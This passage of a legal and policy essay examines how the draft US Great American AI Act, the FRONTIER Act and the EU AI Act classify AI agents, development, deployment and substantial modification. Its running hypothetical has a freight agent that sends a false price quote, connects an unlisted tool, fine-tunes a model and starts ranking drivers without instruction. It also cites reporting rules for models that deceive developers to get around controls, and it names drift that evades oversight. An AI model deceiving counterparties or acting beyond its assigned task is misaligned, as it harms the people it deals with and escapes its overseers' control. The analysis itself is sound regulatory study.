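Close readers of the draft disagree about how many existing laws it would override. Bullock calls the draft the best federal proposal so far on the risks of the most capable models, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override too much.

Much of the disagreement is about the words "specifically regulating". According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses them, so no court has interpreted them. They are narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with some connection to the subject. But they seem broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on junk email, which covers only state laws that explicitly name the subject. Bullock therefore expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording.

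There is precedent for this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. If the Court had allowed the ban, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a rule about sales.

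Bullock draws a test for AI laws from such cases. Courts would probably hold that the draft overrides a state law if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop a model, even if the law is written for deployers. Bullock thinks the draft could override some laws meant to make chatbots safe for children.

The Out of Control essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* criticizes Bullock for often writing of laws regulating "AI development" when the draft refers to AI *model* development. Companies release perhaps dozens of significant frontier models a year, but people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and probably millions. State laws typically use "developer" for someone who builds a system, and much of what that person does would count as deployment under the draft. The essay therefore argues that most state AI laws would survive even if courts adopted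 Bullock's test.

The table compares their views with the list from Trahan's office. A dash means the source gives no view on that law by name.

| State law | What it regulates | Bullock | *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* | Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risks from the most capable models | Fall | Fall | Fall, with federal versions in their place |
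| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Almost certainly falls | Parts probably fall | Falls |
| California's SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | — | — | Partly falls |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, building systems intended to produce illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly falls | Survives | — |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Automated decisions about individuals | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives | — |
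| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Safety duties for companies that offer chatbots | Might fall | Survives | — |

The essay makes the stronger case about the Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws. The Texas law concerns systems, and it doesn't let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho's law requires measures such as disclosures and procedures for responding to users who mention suicide, which a company can add around a model it didn't train. It also exempts the model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

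But the watermarking law doesn't fit the narrow reading well. It applies to AI companies with more than a million monthly users, so it seems to regulate products people already use. Yet Trahan's office says the draft would override part of it. The office's list wouldn't bind a court, but it suggests that one of the draft's sponsors understands "model development" to cover more than the weights.

ARI goes further than Bullock and regards child-safety rules for chatbots as development rules "by definition", because it thinks companies can comply only by training models differently. If courts agreed, the draft would override those rules. The filters and controls that the essay lists count against ARI's view, at least for rules that require reasonable precautions rather than perfect behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious. It expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to be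 easier to preserve than one that requires companies to change how they train, test or design a model before release, but it points out that many state laws don't separate the two. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists the boundary between development and deployment among the important questions the draft raises.

For agents, the result of Bullock's test would depend on the technology. A state law that barred purchasing agents from quoting false prices should survive, because the software firm could comply by checking each price before the agent sends it. If the law instead barred purchasing agents from misleading anyone in any way, a laboratory could argue that the law is really about training, because no check in the scaffold can ensure this today. That argument would fail if someone later built software that reliably detected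 deception, even though the wording of the state and federal laws would not have changed. Judges would have to decide what scaffolds can do, probably with the help of experts who disagree, and their answer might be out of date before the three years were up.

Few states have written laws specifically for agents yet, so what happens to future laws may matter more than anything in the table. Bullock makes this point about AI laws in general and considers losing the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029 a bigger problem than losing existing ones.

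### The script and the fine-tuned model

Under the definitions, most of the agent's actions in the freight example are clearly use. When the agent renegotiates contracts, connects a tool, starts a subagent or quotes a price, it changes no weights, and the laboratory has already deployed the model. A state law regulating any of these acts would survive.

The script that the agent saves in step 3 is only slightly harder to classify. The draft defines a model as a set of weights, and the script doesn't change them. Under the draft, saving the script therefore happens after deployment, and states could regulate it. Someone who thinks of development as building a system could still reasonably call it development, since later runs will use the script, particularly if an engineer at the software firm would otherwise have written it.

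Fine-tuning, in step 6, does change weights, and the draft names it as an example of development. But it counts as development only if a developer performs or directs it before the model's deployment.

Whether the fine-tuning comes before deployment depends on which model one means. The agent presumably started with a small model that someone had already released. If a model is a set of weights, as the definition says, then new weights make a new model that nobody has deployed yet, and the agent is developing it. But the definition of development also mentions "substantially modifying" a model's weights, which suggests that a model can change and still be the same model. In that case the fine-tuning came after deployment, and states could regulate it. (EU law deals with changes after release through a separate test.) Either way, the development stage would be short, because the agent could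 use the fine-tuned model in a negotiation minutes after the training ended.

It is even less clear that a developer performed or directed the fine-tuning. The laboratory trained a different model and knew nothing about this one. The software firm wrote a scaffold that allowed the agent to start a training run, which is weaker than directing it to start one. The manager at the distributor directed the agent to cut freight costs and may not know what fine-tuning is.

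A court could treat whatever the agent does as the act of the company running it. The distributor would then have fine-tuned a model and become a model developer, though nobody who worked there had decided to do so or knew about it. Or a court could require a person to have decided on the fine-tuning. In that case, no developer would have performed or directed it, so it wouldn't count as development, even though the weights had changed.

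If courts required a human decision, a state could regulate fine-tuning by agents but couldn't specifically regulate the same work when an engineer at the distributor did it on purpose. That odd result is a reason to expect courts to choose the first approach, since companies can't usually avoid a legal category by automating the work. But the draft's definitions don't settle the larger question of how the law attributes an agent's act to a company.

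The distributor would probably notice little difference, because a small model fine-tuned on freight records is far below the size at which the federal duties begin. The larger effect would be on a state's power to make its own rules for such cases, for example by requiring companies to keep a record whenever an agent trains a model.

The definition is easier to apply inside a laboratory. If researchers tell an agent to train the company's next model, a developer has directed the work and the work comes before release, so the definition fits even if the agent chooses the data and settings. It becomes hard to apply only when an agent starts to develop a model partway through a job that its user thinks of as something else.

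### After the November elections

Congress has not passed the Great American AI Act. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about risks, audits by outside organisations, and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, along with protections for children. The bill's test is whether a state law puts a duty on developers in one of those three areas, whereas under the June draft the main test is whether the law specifically regulates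 model development. A state law requiring laboratories to train models not to deceive trading partners would probably survive the bill, because it concerns none of those areas. The agent's fine-tuning would also matter less, because even if it made the distributor a developer, the distributor would be exempt only from state duties in those areas.

The narrower scope still leaves some uncertainty. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses an earlier statute's definitions of AI and AI model, whereas the June draft defined a model as a set of weights. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts interpreted "developer" broadly.

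The bill also gives more attention to what models do on their own, and it would require developers to report some acts that no person chose. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls would also count, if this happened outside a planned test and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft's definition had left out this kind of deception.

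Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and they are already changing it. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override less protective state laws but leave stricter ones in place. States could then add to the federal duties on developers, and courts would have to decide which of two laws was more protective. The president could also veto a new bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that threat to push Congress towards lighter rules.

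## Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act sorts activities by whether they come before or after a model's release, whereas the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mainly sorts companies by their role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act also uses the word "operator", but only as a collective term for providers, deployers and several other parties, so the word doesn't refer specifically to whoever is running a system.

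Under the Act, people who use AI for "a personal non-professional activity" are not deployers. If the person behind the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer ran it as a hobby, the agent had no deployer.

### Two sets of rules for one agent

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The Act regulates these models in one chapter and high-risk AI systems in another, so Nannini and colleagues count an agent built on another company's model as two regulatory objects. In the freight example, the laboratory and the software firm each have duties only for their own part.

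The laboratory has the heaviest duties if its model poses "systemic risk", either because training took more than 10^25 computing operations or because the Commission designates the model as such. The laboratory must then assess and reduce the model's risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

The firm's duties depend on whether its agent is high-risk. If it is, the firm must manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and design the agent to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the agent, the firm must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the agent against the Act's requirements. Afterwards, the firm must monitor the agent's performance and report serious incidents.

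Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They help oversee high-risk systems, and some must assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. Whatever the level of risk, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Real supply chains can have more links than this. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a taxonomy that puts fine-tuners and integrators between the model's provider and the deployer. The software firm would be an integrator.

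Different regulators can also enforce the two sets of rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under a 2026 amendment, it also supervises most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore normally oversee Anthropic as the provider of Claude Code, but a national authority would normally oversee a software firm that sold a similar coding agent built on Anthropic's model.

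### What the Commission has said about agents

According to the European Commission, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. This reading is reasonable because the Act defines an AI system as one that is designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy", can influence "physical or virtual environments" through its outputs, and may adapt after deployment.

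The Commission also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". It says the AI Office will consider strategies to address the risks of agents if necessary, and it has invited bids for technical help in evaluating agents' safety and security. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Newer guidance covers agents only as part of other subjects. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on providers' transparency obligations on July 20, 2026. These obligations apply to any agent intended to interact with people or generate content. The Commission's draft guidelines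 on high-risk systems, published in May, discuss agents made of several linked parts.

### Why intended purpose matters so much

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The Act exempts some systems on the list that do only minor tasks.

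The *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends for the system, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For the listed uses, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk. The provider therefore strongly influences the risk class of its own product before anyone uses it.

A system's autonomy has little effect on whether it is high-risk. An assistant that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a manager reviews every ranking. An agent that negotiates freight contracts is not high-risk, even if it works alone. Human involvement matters only when a provider claims the exemption, where it can help show that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task or improves work a person has already finished.

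This is easy to apply to a product with one job, but many agents have no single job. Nannini and colleagues note that most agents share a similar design, yet an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that processes invoices usually isn't. A general office agent might do both tasks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promoted them. If the software firm sold its agent for "all your office work" and showed it shortlisting job applicants in a demonstration, the agent would be high-risk even if the terms of service ruled out recruitment.

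This closes an obvious loophole. But the draft contains only a request that providers describe limits clearly and consistently, with no stated requirement that the software enforce them. A firm could apparently keep a very capable agent out of the high-risk class by marketing it only for purchasing, even if the agent would shortlist job applicants for anyone who asked.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission lists the guidelines as a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded predicts that even the draft will influence how national authorities read the law from 2027.

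An agent can also move into high-risk work without anyone intending it. Suppose the freight agent decides that self-employed drivers would be cheaper than carriers and starts ranking drivers to choose whom to hire. This might well be a high-risk use, because the employment area of the list includes "access to self-employment" and self-employed people are natural persons under the draft guidelines. But the intended purpose hasn't changed, because it depends on what the software firm wrote about its product.

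The Act also addresses "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An agent's own choice of subgoal doesn't fit this definition neatly, but a regulator could argue that a manager giving an agent a broad goal is foreseeable human behaviour, and that the software firm should have expected what followed.

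### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company that starts as a deployer can later take on a provider's duties. *Article 25*, in the Commission's edition, gives three ways for this to happen to a deployer or another third party:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and the system remains high-risk.
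3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

The third route doesn't require any technical work. If the distributor began using its purchasing agent to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would then stop being the provider of "that specific AI system".

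The distributor would owe the more demanding set of duties although it knows much less than the firm about how the agent works, so the first provider has to help. Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows that the 2024 text already required the first provider to cooperate closely and supply necessary information. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), spells out that the first provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

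The firm does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Software firms therefore have a reason to put such a statement in every contract. A distributor that ignored it would have a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information needed to carry them out.

This exemption is in some tension with the draft guidelines. If a firm's advertising promotes high-risk uses, the guidelines would treat its agent as high-risk from the start, despite a disclaimer. The customer then hasn't made the system high-risk, and the firm should remain the provider. But the third route applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the firm could argue that it had classified the agent as ordinary and the customer changed its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which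 may settle the point.

It is also unclear how the article applies to the agent that starts ranking drivers. Someone must "modify the intended purpose", but no one at the distributor has modified anything. A regulator could treat the agent's choice as the distributor's own. If it didn't, an agent could be doing high-risk work while no company had the duties of a high-risk provider.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must set out the information and access the provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The provider can make these agreements only if it knows who its suppliers are. In step 2 of the freight example, the agent connected a rate-comparison tool that nobody had listed. If a high-risk agent did the same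 with a commercial tool, the provider might have no agreement with the company behind it.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them back to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, such as recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of their connection to a regulated product. The original date was 2 August 2027.

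The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so for now a deployer can't acquire high-risk duties by changing an agent's intended purpose.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin get a further grace period until their design changes significantly. Companies update agents often, so how long this period lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

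Other parts of the Act already apply. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that enforcement for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The transparency rules for systems began to apply the same day. The European Parliament's research service expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028.

### Roles in the freight example

If all the companies do business in the EU, the main roles are easy to assign. The laboratory provides the model, the software firm provides the agent, and the distributor deploys it. The manager who typed the instruction is probably not a separate deployer, because the manager uses the agent under the distributor's authority.

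The roles in the table depend on how the distributor gets its agent, but the laboratory is the provider of the model in every row.

| How the distributor gets the agent | Provider of the agent | Deployer | Who supervises the agent's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it from the software firm | Software firm | Distributor | National authority |
| Buys it from the laboratory | Laboratory | Distributor | AI Office |
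| Builds it in-house on the laboratory's model | Distributor | Distributor | National authority |

In the last row, the distributor never sells the system, but it is still a provider because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". It would owe the duties of both a provider and a deployer. The same instruction from the manager to an identical agent could leave the distributor in a quite different legal position.

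Some cases fall between buying and building. A company is also a provider if it "has an AI system developed", and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it is hard to decide how much control this requires when a company outsources the work. It is similarly unclear whether a distributor that sets up an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's Breeze is configuring the platform's product or developing its own.

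The main agent can't be the provider or deployer of the subagent it started in step 4, because the Act reserves those roles for people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. It also didn't set the subagent's intended purpose in the legal sense, because that purpose comes from a provider's documents, not from a prompt.

The simplest answer is that the subagent is part of the product the software firm sold. The firm wrote the scaffold that can start subagents, so it is the provider of the whole product, including the subagent, and the distributor is the deployer. The draft guidelines support this by analogy. Where linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system, so that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, considers this a helpful signal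 for agentic systems. However, the passage covers only classification, not who provides the combined system.

The answer changes if the main agent hires another company's negotiating agent over the internet. That company is the provider of the negotiating agent. The distributor would presumably be the deployer of both agents, although no one there knew about the second. The phrase "using an AI system under its authority" can cover the second agent if the distributor's authority over the main agent extends to whatever that agent uses, but the Act doesn't specify whether it does.

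Nearly every part of the freight example has an identifiable provider and deployer under the Act, but neither has many duties because buying freight is not a high-risk use. The software firm must follow the transparency rules if the agent deals with people at the carriers, and the distributor must support its staff's understanding of AI. The ban on harmful manipulation might apply to the false quote, but only if the deception was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and one carrier's loss on one contract may not be enough.

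### Whether fixed roles and products suit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system's boundary can be drawn when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that human actors have clearly separate roles. They call these workable for many conventional systems but "brittle" for agents. They also expect rules built around a particular model or system to miss risks from where and how an agent is deployed.

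Their opening example includes the later history of Anthropic's shop experiment, Project Vend. With newer models and better tools, the shopkeeping agent did much better than before in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessment of its performance at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to what happened at the newspaper. This is one anecdote about a small business, but it illustrates why a regulator may learn little about an agent from testing done before release.

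Provider and deployer remain separate roles even when an agent chooses its own actions. The provider's model makes choices during each run that a deployer's staff would once have made, and in Claude Code's auto mode the provider's software also approves most actions. But the distributor still decides whether to use an agent for freight, what the agent may access and whether someone checks its messages. The provider can't make those decisions for every customer. The deployer's share of the decisions shrinks but doesn't disappear as agents become more autonomous, and the smaller share is a reason to adjust the duties. Where one company holds both roles, as with the in-house agent, it has both sets of duties under the Act.

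Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the existing law. They think it deliberately leaves "agent" undefined, because a definition based on what systems do won't need rewriting whenever designs change. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The provider's basic task is therefore to list all of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and all the people affected.

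An inventory of the freight agent's possible actions would be useful. If the software firm had listed "chooses between individual drivers", it could have blocked that action or prepared for the high-risk duties. But the firm also let the agent connect new tools and write its own scripts, so nobody can list everything it will do unless the firm first restricts it to approved tools and actions. Even a complete list might describe an action only as "sends messages to carriers", which covers both honest and dishonest messages.

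Nannini and colleagues recognise part of this problem, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. The two papers therefore disagree less about open-ended agents than they first seem to. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change course, while Nannini and colleagues' reading requires the provider of a high-risk agent to change the product. The second approach seems workable for high-risk uses, since an agent that screens job applicants, for example, can work with a short, fixed list of tools.

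It offers much less for the freight agent, because knowing more about what an ordinary system does adds few duties. This is a problem for the carrier because the Act bases most duties on a system's purpose, and the agent's purpose was never to lie.

Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on purpose, as the 2026 amendment shows. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, but a provider can break it even without that purpose if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system's design and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent them. If an agent produced such an image on its own initiative, the deployer would not be in breach, but the provider might be.

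## When an agent's changes after release count as development

A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, but an agent can keep changing after the sale. It may save a script for later runs, build up a memory of past jobs or fine-tune a model. Under the EU's AI Act, an unplanned change can turn the agent into a new system that needs a new assessment. An agent's actions during use can therefore restart work that the law expects of a developer.

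### What counts as a substantial modification

The Act's term for such a change is *substantial modification*. The definition, in Article 3(23), has four conditions:

1. Something about an AI system changes.
2. The change comes after the system goes on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
4. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

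The first condition covers much more than weights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that regulators look at the model, the tools and prompts around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. The definition doesn't specify who makes the change, so an agent's change to itself can qualify. Under the draft Great American AI Act, by contrast, an act counts as development only if a developer performs or directs it. Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes a deployer a provider only if the deployer makes the modification. If a regulator didn't attribute the agent's act to the deployer, the original provider would presumably have to carry out the new assessment.

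It is not always clear when a system is released. Companies often give some users of a live service an updated version to compare it with the old one. Schnurr points out that this comparison could count as developing the new version or as deploying a modified system. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The third condition depends on the provider's own documents. The change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Two providers could make the same update to similar products, and only the one that hadn't planned for it would need a new assessment.

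What it means to "affect" compliance is less clear. An update that makes a system more accurate affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement, but requiring a new assessment for every improvement would be odd. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to EU product law, bases its test on whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. *Recital 128* of the Act seems stricter, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture.

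Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided, it is uncertain whether that counts as one. Lowering the cut-off may still change the risks, even though the code stays the same.

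The part of the definition about intended purpose matters less for agents, because the provider's documents set that purpose, and they don't change when an agent takes on new kinds of work. Schnurr also thinks the Act's rules on changed purposes are poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour, and asks for guidance.

After a substantial modification, the system has to go through a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, the *Blue Guide* lets the provider skip tests of anything the change didn't affect.

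These rules apply only after an initial assessment, which only high-risk systems need. The purchasing agent in the freight example is not high-risk, so no change it makes to itself can be a substantial modification that triggers a new assessment. Suppose instead that the software firm sells the same agent for choosing and hiring self-employed drivers, which would probably be a high-risk use.

### Three ways an agent changes while it runs

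Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases.

Anticipated adaptation is the ordinary behaviour of a well-documented agent, such as picking tools from a documented list, using what it read earlier in the session, and looking up documents as needed. None of this is a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and assessed its risks.

Continued learning changes the model's weights after release, for example when the driver-hiring agent fine-tunes its model on the firm's past hires. Nannini and colleagues call such a change a "candidate" for substantial modification if the provider didn't assess it in advance.

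They consider drift the hardest case. An agent may find uses for its tools that the provider never expected, combine tools to do work outside its documented scope, or find ways around oversight. It may also build up a memory that gradually changes how it works. Suppose the driver-hiring agent notes after each job which drivers replied quickly. After six months it may rank drivers mainly by speed of reply, although no one decided that it should and its weights have not changed.

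These cases overlap. A provider can plan for changes to an agent's weights, and it can also test how the agent behaves as its memory fills up. If it does that testing, accumulated memory counts as anticipated adaptation. The legal questions are whether the provider foresaw the change and whether the change affects compliance, and a change in weights is only a reason to ask them.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that the law's underlying idea doesn't suit agents. Under the *Blue Guide*'s test for software updates, a modified product counts as new only if someone makes it available or puts it into service. The guide's drafters had separate updates in mind, such as a new version of a device's firmware. An agent can change a little every day without anyone distributing it again, and Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

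The AI Act resolves part of that problem. *Article 43* (European Commission edition) requires a new assessment of a substantially modified system even if the system is not distributed again and "continues to be used by the current deployer".

Gradual change remains a problem. If the driver-hiring agent adds three lines to its memory each day, a year's additions may affect compliance even if no single day's do. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small changes have together become a substantial one. Schnurr acknowledges that the check would add to companies' costs, but it seems better suited to memory than assessing each change separately. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, are among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared,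 though the publisher says its research is independent.

### Whether agents with untraceable drift can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if nobody can trace their drift. They reason that a provider has to know whether its agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. A provider that can't detect drift can't show that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, or that it is monitoring the agent properly after the sale.

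*Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition, supports this argument by requiring that a high-risk system be able to log events relevant for "identifying situations that may result" in a substantial modification. If the driver-hiring agent can rewrite its memory without leaving a record, the logs lack the events the provider would need to identify such situations.

But Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not an explanation of the agent's behaviour. If the software firm logs every tool the agent connects, every file it edits and every line it adds to its memory, the firm can see that the memory changed and investigate, even if it can't say why the agent now prefers some drivers. The article also requires only traceability that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The conclusion therefore holds for agents that change without leaving usable records, but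 not necessarily for every agent whose behaviour is hard to explain.

There is also some evidence that providers can detect drift. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, which found that the decline of multi-agent systems was measurable, but that it was nonlinear and would be hard to catch with current monitoring tools.

The word "currently" is wrong because the requirements do not yet apply. Nannini and colleagues called them "already binding" in April 2026, but the European Union has since postponed them. These requirements would not stop a firm from selling the driver-hiring agent today with no logs. The argument is better read as a warning about what firms must fix before December 2027, when the duties for such uses begin.

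Firms have little guidance yet. The European Parliament's research service reports that only one technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standards for logging, oversight and robustness were still in development. A firm can comply without following a standard, but it must then show in its own way that its agent meets the requirements.

Drift could also cut short the grace period for agents already on the market by then. A recital in the amending law extends that period to further copies of the same type, as long as the design "remains unchanged". The recital doesn't cover an agent that rewrites part of its own scaffold at one customer's site and so would differ from every other copy the firm has sold.

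Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may handle the same request differently on Monday and Tuesday. This ordinary variation isn't a substantial modification, or drift in any useful sense, because the system itself hasn't changed. But an outside observer will find it hard to tell this variation from a change to the system.

Suppose the driver-hiring agent shortlisted 50% of the women who applied in March and 46% of those who applied in September. Chance could easily produce that gap if 200 women applied each month, but would almost never produce it if 20,000 did. Even then, the September applicants might have been different, so the gap wouldn't prove that the agent had changed.

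Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of the agent's state at set intervals, including its list of tools, its memory and the policies that limit it. The software firm could then run the March and September versions many times on the same applications. A difference that persisted across the runs would show that the agent had drifted. Without saved versions, Nannini and colleagues say, drift and normal variation "become indistinguishable". They also propose automatic alerts when behaviour passes a set limit, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change counts as a substantial modification.

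This seems right, and the engineering is familiar from ordinary software. It works less well for an agent that uses outside services, because the firm can save its own files but not the state of someone else's website. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital where one system's risk scores feed several others. An approved update to the scoring system could make another vendor's warning system less reliable, even though nobody had changed the warning system.

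### Approving changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes at the start. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description could cover an agent that learns by saving notes or scripts, as well as one that updates its weights, though no court has decided the point.

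The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices that contain AI. In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the agency describes a *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits along with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. The plan has three parts:

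- **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, and says whether it will happen automatically and whether it will be the same on every device.
- **A protocol for making them.** This explains where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users.
- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

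The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan for an AI system that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the system misses no more tumours than before.

The EU's rule involves much less outside scrutiny. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent body. The software firm would decide which changes to the driver-hiring agent to approve in advance, and a regulator might see the plan only after something went wrong.

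A plan of this kind would suit some of the agent's changes, because each would have a known cause and a test. For example, the firm could plan to retrain the model every three months on new applications and to reject any version that was less accurate or treated groups of drivers less equally.

Open-ended tool use is much harder to list. Even if the firm approves only 20 tools, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls (20⁵). Most would be pointless or harmless, but the firm can't test them all to find the exceptions. If the agent can connect any tool it finds online, the firm can't even list the tools, because it doesn't know what each one will do, who runs it or whether it will work the same way next month. An agent that writes its own scripts can in effect make new tools without limit.

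The firm could instead set limits in advance, such as letting the agent connect only tools that read data, running every new script in an isolated environment, and allowing a script to be reused only after it has passed a fixed set of tests. The firm would then have foreseen that the agent would write scripts, and checked the process for controlling them, without knowing what any script would contain. Schnurr's account of Article 43(4) could allow this, because changes can fall outside the regime if they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

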